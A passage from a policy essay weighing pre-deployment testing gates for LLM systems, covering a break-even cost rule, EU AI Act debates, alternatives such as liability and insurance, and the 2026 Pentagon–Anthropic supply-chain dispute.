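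Samples often miss rare, dangerous errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten are dangerous. A 10 per cent sample has about a 35 per cent chance of missing all ten, and a 5 per cent sample about 60 per cent. The deployer therefore also needs reports from pharmacists and patients, and records of hospital admissions where the law allows their use. One confirmed serious case should be enough to pause renewals of the drug involved, even if the monthly figures look normal.

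Withdrawal can harm people if nobody plans for it. Someone whose blood pressure pills run out on Friday needs another way to renew them. Before doctors stop reviewing every case, the company should show that it can bring in enough doctors to handle all pending requests within a day or two. It should also be able to use its logs to find and contact everyone a fault might have affected. A withdrawn system should pass the test it failed, using new cases, before it returns, and then start again with a doctor reviewing every renewal.

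## The case for and against making trust a gate

A deployer who runs all of these tests, releases the system in stages and keeps staff ready to take over will spend months and a lot of money before the system helps anyone. Critics say this hurts the people the system is meant to help. Some supporters want governments to require such tests of every deployer. A voluntary gate is easier to defend than a compulsory one, because a deployer that sets its own rule can change it when it does more harm than good.

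### What speaks for a gate

The people an LLM harms often had no say in its use. A family applying for emergency housing can't choose another office that sorts applications without AI. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, point out that citizens often have to use and pay for public services whether or not they want AI involved. Workers can be in the same position. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift driver whose new truck has AI emergency braking. The truck doesn't brake when a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, because the system fails to recognise a person.

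One reply is that the family couldn't choose which clerk read its application under the old arrangement either, and that clerks miss urgent cases too. A lack of choice therefore doesn't show that the new system is worse, but it does mean that the family can't protect itself by going elsewhere, so somebody has to check the system on its behalf.

Supporters also argue that some harm is permanent. A stroke caused by the wrong medicine can't be reversed by a refund, as a rent overcharge can. But delay can also cause permanent harm. If the tool would have spotted an urgent case that a clerk missed, another six months of testing could harm the family involved just as badly. Permanence is therefore a reason for a gate only where the harm from a bad system is worse, or more likely, than the harm from waiting.

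A gate also makes quality visible to buyers, who otherwise can't see it. If an office can't tell which providers are careful, it has no reason to pay careful providers more, and they lose business. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. Published test results could also show buyers quality without banning any product, but only if buyers read them and the tests resemble the buyer's own use.

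A more practical argument for the gate is that an office has more leverage before it signs a contract. It can then insist on logs, test results and notice of model changes. Two years later, its staff have forgotten the old procedure, and the provider knows that leaving would be expensive.

The US government now uses its leverage in this way through an AI clause written by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must acknowledge uncertainty. A small housing office has far less leverage at any stage, so it would do better to buy jointly with other offices.

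### What a gate costs

Delay is the most serious drawback, and the easiest to overlook, because people don't complain about lacking a tool they have never heard of. Suppose the sorting tool would find 50 urgent families a year that clerks miss (an invented figure). Six months of testing would then leave about 25 of them waiting.

The office can reduce this harm by running the tool alongside the clerks during testing. The clerks still decide every case, but if the tool marks an application urgent and the clerk doesn't, a second clerk reads it that day. Some of the 25 families then get help while the office collects its evidence. Utah's prescription pilot began in a similar way, with a doctor approving every renewal. The drawback is that staff have to do the extra reading on top of their usual work.

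A second complaint is that the clerks who currently do the job face no such tests. None of them had to sort 300 applications without a serious error before starting work. The complaint is right about the pass mark, because an office that refuses a tool that makes half as many serious errors as its clerks leaves applicants worse off.

The double-standard objection is less convincing as a case against testing at all. Clerks have training, supervisors and the prospect of losing their jobs, and an LLM's errors follow a different pattern from theirs. Suppose 20 clerks each sort 500 of the year's 10,000 applications. A clerk who undervalues letters in poor English can affect 500 applications, while a tool with the same fault can affect all 10,000. But the office may be able to correct the tool by changing one set of instructions, which is quicker than retraining 20 people. Both facts are reasons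 to look for the fault early. The fairest way to remove the double standard is to give the clerks the same test cases.

Tests also go out of date when the provider replaces the model, so the office has to pay for testing again, sometimes within months.

Finally, a certificate can make people trust a tool more than they should. A caseworker who hears that the tool "passed" may check its marks less carefully, and a manager may stop asking about it. If the tests missed a serious fault, it is then more dangerous because people are less likely to catch it.

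### A break-even rule

All of these costs and benefits can go into one comparison. On average, a gate pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *C*

where

- *p* is the share of systems that are unsound;
- *d* is the chance that the tests catch an unsound system;
- *H* is the harm avoided by stopping one;
- *f* is the share of sound systems that the tests wrongly refuse;
- *B* is the benefit lost when that happens;
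- *C* is the cost of testing and delay.

The left side is the harm that the gate prevents on average, and the right side is what it costs.

Suppose one system in ten is unsound, and the tests catch 70 per cent of unsound systems but wrongly refuse 20 per cent of sound ones. Each wrong refusal loses €3 million of benefit, and testing and delay cost €0.5 million per system. (These figures, and all the others in this part, are invented.) The gate's expected cost per system is 0.9 × 0.2 × €3 million + €0.5 million, or €1.04 million. If an unsound system would do €20 million of harm, the gate prevents an expected 0.1 × 0.7 × €20 million, or €1.4 million, of harm per system, so it is worth having. If the harm would be €10 million, the gate prevents only €0.7 million and isn't worth having. The break-even level of harm is €1.04 million divided by 0.07, or about €14.9 million.

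| Change to the example | Harm at which the gate breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | €14.9 million |
| 20% of systems are unsound | €7.0 million |
| 5% of systems are unsound | €30.6 million |
| Tests catch only half of unsound systems | €20.8 million |
| Tests wrongly refuse 10% of sound systems | €11.0 million |
| Testing and delay cost twice as much | €22.0 million |

Whether the gate is worthwhile depends most on the share of unsound systems, which is also the figure an office is least likely to know. If the gate is worthwhile at both the lowest and the highest plausible share, the office can go ahead without knowing the exact figure. If it is worthwhile only at the highest, a short trial run on old cases may be more useful than further argument about the estimate.

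*H* is easy to overstate because whatever the office would use instead of the unsound system can also do harm. If the tool would do €20 million of harm and the clerks who would replace it would do €8 million, stopping the tool avoids only €12 million, which is too little to justify the gate in the original example.

Unearned confidence adds another cost. Let *K* be the extra harm an unsound system does because people are less careful after it passes. The probability that a system is unsound and passes the gate is *p*(1 − *d*), or 3 per cent in the example, so the added expected cost is 0.03 × *K*. With €20 million at stake, the gate's expected net benefit before this cost is €0.36 million, so *K* would have to exceed €12 million to outweigh it.

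Expiry can do more damage to the sum. If two new models arrive during the year and the office repeats every test at full price, *C* rises to €1.5 million and the gate no longer pays, even at €20 million. If rerunning stored cases is enough and costs €50,000 each time, *C* is only €0.6 million and it still does. (This leaves out whatever new faults the retests catch.)

The rule adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The office pays for the tests, while the families bear most of the harm, so an office that counts only its own money will test too little. A system whose total gains exceed its losses can also break the law or severely harm a few people who gain nothing from it, and the net gain doesn't excuse either.

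### Acceptable to whom?

Any gate needs someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "carrying an acceptable risk". Under the proposal, developers would mostly judge what was acceptable, with outside auditors for some systems.

One of the two ideas can apply without the other. A developer might accept 40 urgent families being wrongly marked as routine in exchange for a much faster service. The number may even be right, but choosing it means weighing one group's loss against another's gain, and knowing how to build the tool doesn't qualify anyone to do that. Laux and colleagues also worry about the auditors, because developers would pay them and seemed free to choose among them, so a lenient auditor could expect more work.

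Their most radical claim is that it is futile to label a complex system "trustworthy" before it goes on the market. They think an organisation has to maintain trustworthiness over time through checks, communication and accountability. This is a good argument against the label but a weaker one against the gate, because an office still has to decide at some point whether to switch the system on. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* is more favourable to certification. It treats the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules, as a shortcut for people who can't check a system themselves. Regulators supervise how providers award the mark, so on this view its reliability depends largely on the quality of that supervision.

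Mehmet Unver goes further, arguing in an essay in *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025) that the AI Act replaces trust between people with compliance. The result is displaced trust, in which procedures and audits substitute for public judgment. This can open a "trust gap" between systems designed to be trusted and systems that people do trust. Unver proposes to remedy this by giving the public a part in overseeing AI.

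Public participation can't replace the tests, since a meeting of applicants won't reveal how often the tool is wrong. But someone must also decide how many errors are too many, which testing alone can't settle, and applicants have as good a claim to make that decision as anyone. Laux and colleagues also favour participation, and The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* mentions their idea of putting laypeople on the board that assesses the risks. A housing office could involve the public cheaply by having a few former applicants help set the tests' pass marks before anyone sees the results.

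In the same collection, Chiara Toscano argues from the opposite starting point that law should build in distrust of providers and deployers, and that people can reasonably trust AI only because of that distrust. A gate works in much the same way, though this reasoning also means that whoever runs the gate needs oversight.

### Does public trust follow trustworthiness?

If people noticed which systems were better and trusted them more, public trust would be a useful sign that gates work. The studies that Laux and colleagues reviewed suggest that people often respond to other things:

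- In an experiment on forecasting world events and reoffending, people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human expert's. How transparent the algorithm was made little difference.
- US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, even though they accepted that algorithms might be quicker and cheaper.
- In Japan, more people preferred an AI-assisted plan for nursing care to one made without AI if they heard that a human was still involved in the decision.
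- Among people in China who had just used a tax robot called Tax Baby, using it had no significant relationship with trust in the government.

The Japanese result is the most awkward for anyone using trust as a gate. An office whose reviewers catch 35 per cent of errors can give the same assurance as one whose reviewers catch 90 per cent. Laux and colleagues warn that organisations could exploit this by adding a human who has little or no effect on the outcome.

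These studies date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used an LLM, and none of them had participants from the EU. Larger and newer surveys won't settle the matter if their questions are only about AI in general. Laux and colleagues criticise survey questions about trust in AI scientists as a group, because a respondent may trust some and not others. In a useful international survey, researchers would ask people about particular systems with known test results, then check whether people trust the better systems more. Until someone does that, a deployer shouldn't treat a rise or fall in public trust as evidence of a system's quality.

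### The complaint about overregulation

A compulsory gate can also be badly designed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 1 September 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU's decision to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems left the Act's real faults in place. Technical standards are unfinished, and they have to cover fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that works in one may mean almost nothing in another. Few auditing bodies are qualified to check a product against several EU laws at once. Companies that join a regulatory sandbox can avoid fines if they act in good faith, but they remain liable for any harm they cause.

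Raposo's strongest point is that complicated rules favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time". In the break-even rule, *f* therefore differs between providers. If, to use invented figures, the process wrongly stops 10 per cent of sound systems from large companies and 40 per cent from small ones, the public loses good products and the remaining companies face less competition. Raposo adds that complex rules protect rights poorly, since authorities will apply them inconsistently.

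Opponents of deregulation reply that the EU is loosening its rules before anyone knows what they would have done. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that lawmakers reopened the Act before some of its most important safeguards had taken effect. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had asked for a pause "until we better understand the drawbacks". An earlier article from Verfassungsblog (2026) complains that he meant the drawbacks of regulation, not those of using AI in sensitive areas such as health. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry finds the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

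Neither side has good figures for the cost of the high-risk rules, because nobody has yet had to follow them. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* cites Draghi's claim that the EU's privacy law raised European firms' data costs by 20 per cent compared with American firms'. This is a reason to expect digital rules in general to be costly, but it doesn't show how much the high-risk rules would cost.

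Raposo's criticisms are mostly about who certifies systems and against what standard. They apply much less to a housing office that tests its own tool on its past cases, because it can do this without a European standard and without waiting for an outside auditor.

### Alternatives to a gate

Testing before release isn't the only way to control harm.

| Alternative | Works well when | Works badly when |
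|---|---|---|
| Liability | The injured person knows what happened and can prove it | Harm is hidden, or too small for anyone to sue over |
| Monitoring after release | Faults appear quickly and staff can reverse them | Harm is rare or permanent |
| Insurance | Insurers have enough past claims to set a price | One model fails at many customers at once |
| Licensing deployers | An organisation runs many systems that change often | A competent organisation buys a bad system |

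*Liability* leaves providers and deployers free to act and makes them pay for any harm they cause. Toscano describes the American approach as relying on private arrangements and lawsuits after the event, which encourages innovation but means that trust comes late. Liability suits a case like the airline chatbot, where the passenger had a screenshot and a receipt. The forklift driver has no such evidence, since Ståhl and Romani's imagined truck keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Most housing applicants wouldn't know they had a claim. Laux and colleagues cite evidence that discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage than discrimination by a person, so victims may also be less likely to complain.

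*Monitoring* is a more direct alternative to a gate. If it let the office catch a fault early enough to halve the harm, *H* in the earlier example would fall from €20 million to €10 million, and testing beforehand would no longer be worth its cost. That is a good reason to skip heavy tests when a system's mistakes are visible and cheap to reverse, but not when a family could be wrongly marked as routine and nobody would ever reopen the file.

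Insurance could give insurers a financial reason to inspect the system. They can charge careless deployers more and refuse to cover those that keep no logs. However, insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so they have little interest in harm that never leads to a claim. They also face an unusual risk because thousands of customers may use the same model, and a single fault could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

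*Licensing deployers* would test the organisation instead of each system, much as a pharmacy needs a licence to operate but not a new one for every medicine it stocks. An authority could check that a deployer has trained staff, keeps records and can shut a system down. The licence would stay valid when the model changed, which would avoid much of the retesting. But a well-run organisation can still buy a system with a hidden bias, so some tests of the system itself would still be needed.

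*Beyond Digital Pessimism* argues that avoiding risk isn't enough to build trust, and that companies should have continuing duties of confidentiality, transparency, security and loyalty to the people they serve. A duty of loyalty could cover conduct that no one thought to test, although a court would have to decide what loyalty requires of a company that sells an LLM.

Most of these alternatives work better alongside a gate than instead of one. A gate is most useful for severe harm that is hidden or permanent, because the alternatives depend on someone noticing the harm in time or being able to repair it. If an official sees and corrects a drafting assistant's errors the same day, monitoring and ordinary liability are probably enough.

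### Who holds the gate: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A gate gives power to whoever controls it. In 2026 the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) excluded the AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, and two federal courts disagreed about whether it could.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. But Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

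The department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

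Anthropic and the government had therefore each set a gate. Anthropic had decided that its model wasn't fit for certain uses, and the government had deemed the company an unfit supplier. A provider knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers, which is a reason to take its refusals seriously. But voters can remove the officials who answer for military decisions, which they can't do with a company's managers.

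The government's supporters start from that second point. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The government also told the California court that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". When the appeals court in Washington heard the related case, two of its three judges seemed receptive to the government's argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

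Anthropic replied that its restrictions were only contract terms. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company viewed the designation as punishment for refusing a demand and saying so publicly.

Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that the department sent two letters under two statutes, and that Anthropic challenged both designations.

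| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the government, by two votes to one |
| Evidence of risk | Slim; "trust" was the only factor specific to Anthropic | "Ample support" for finding a national-security risk |
| Constitution | Unlawful retaliation for speech, and no fair process beforehand | No constitutional limit crossed |
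| Role of the courts | National security is "not a blank check" | Balancing the risks of new technology is the Secretary's job |

The quotation about ample support comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and the account of the constitutional ruling comes from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three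 major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

The courts differed partly over how far judges should defer to the military, but a deployer can learn from the dispute without settling that question. Both sides had a concern that a buyer could test. The department could reasonably ask whether a supplier might alter or withdraw a model during an operation, and could investigate by checking who has access to the model, who controls updates and what the contract allows. In California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Unpredictability is therefore a reason for caution about every LLM and can't by itself explain excluding one company.

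The scope of a refusal also matters. The California court accepted that the department could buy from whomever it liked, but objected to the wider measures, including barring defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. A government that bars a supplier from a whole market can threaten the company's survival, so it should have to meet a higher standard of evidence than a housing office that turns down a single tool, and it should have to hear the company first.

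Vague criteria are easier to misuse. The GSA's clause lets the government evaluate LLMs for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries thought officials could still use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor, though less easily than under earlier drafts. A requirement that "the supplier must be trustworthy" is vague in the same way. If gatekeepers have to write down the test, the evidence and the pass mark before any dispute begins, they will find it harder to refuse a supplier for some other reason, and a supplier that fails will know what to fix or challenge.
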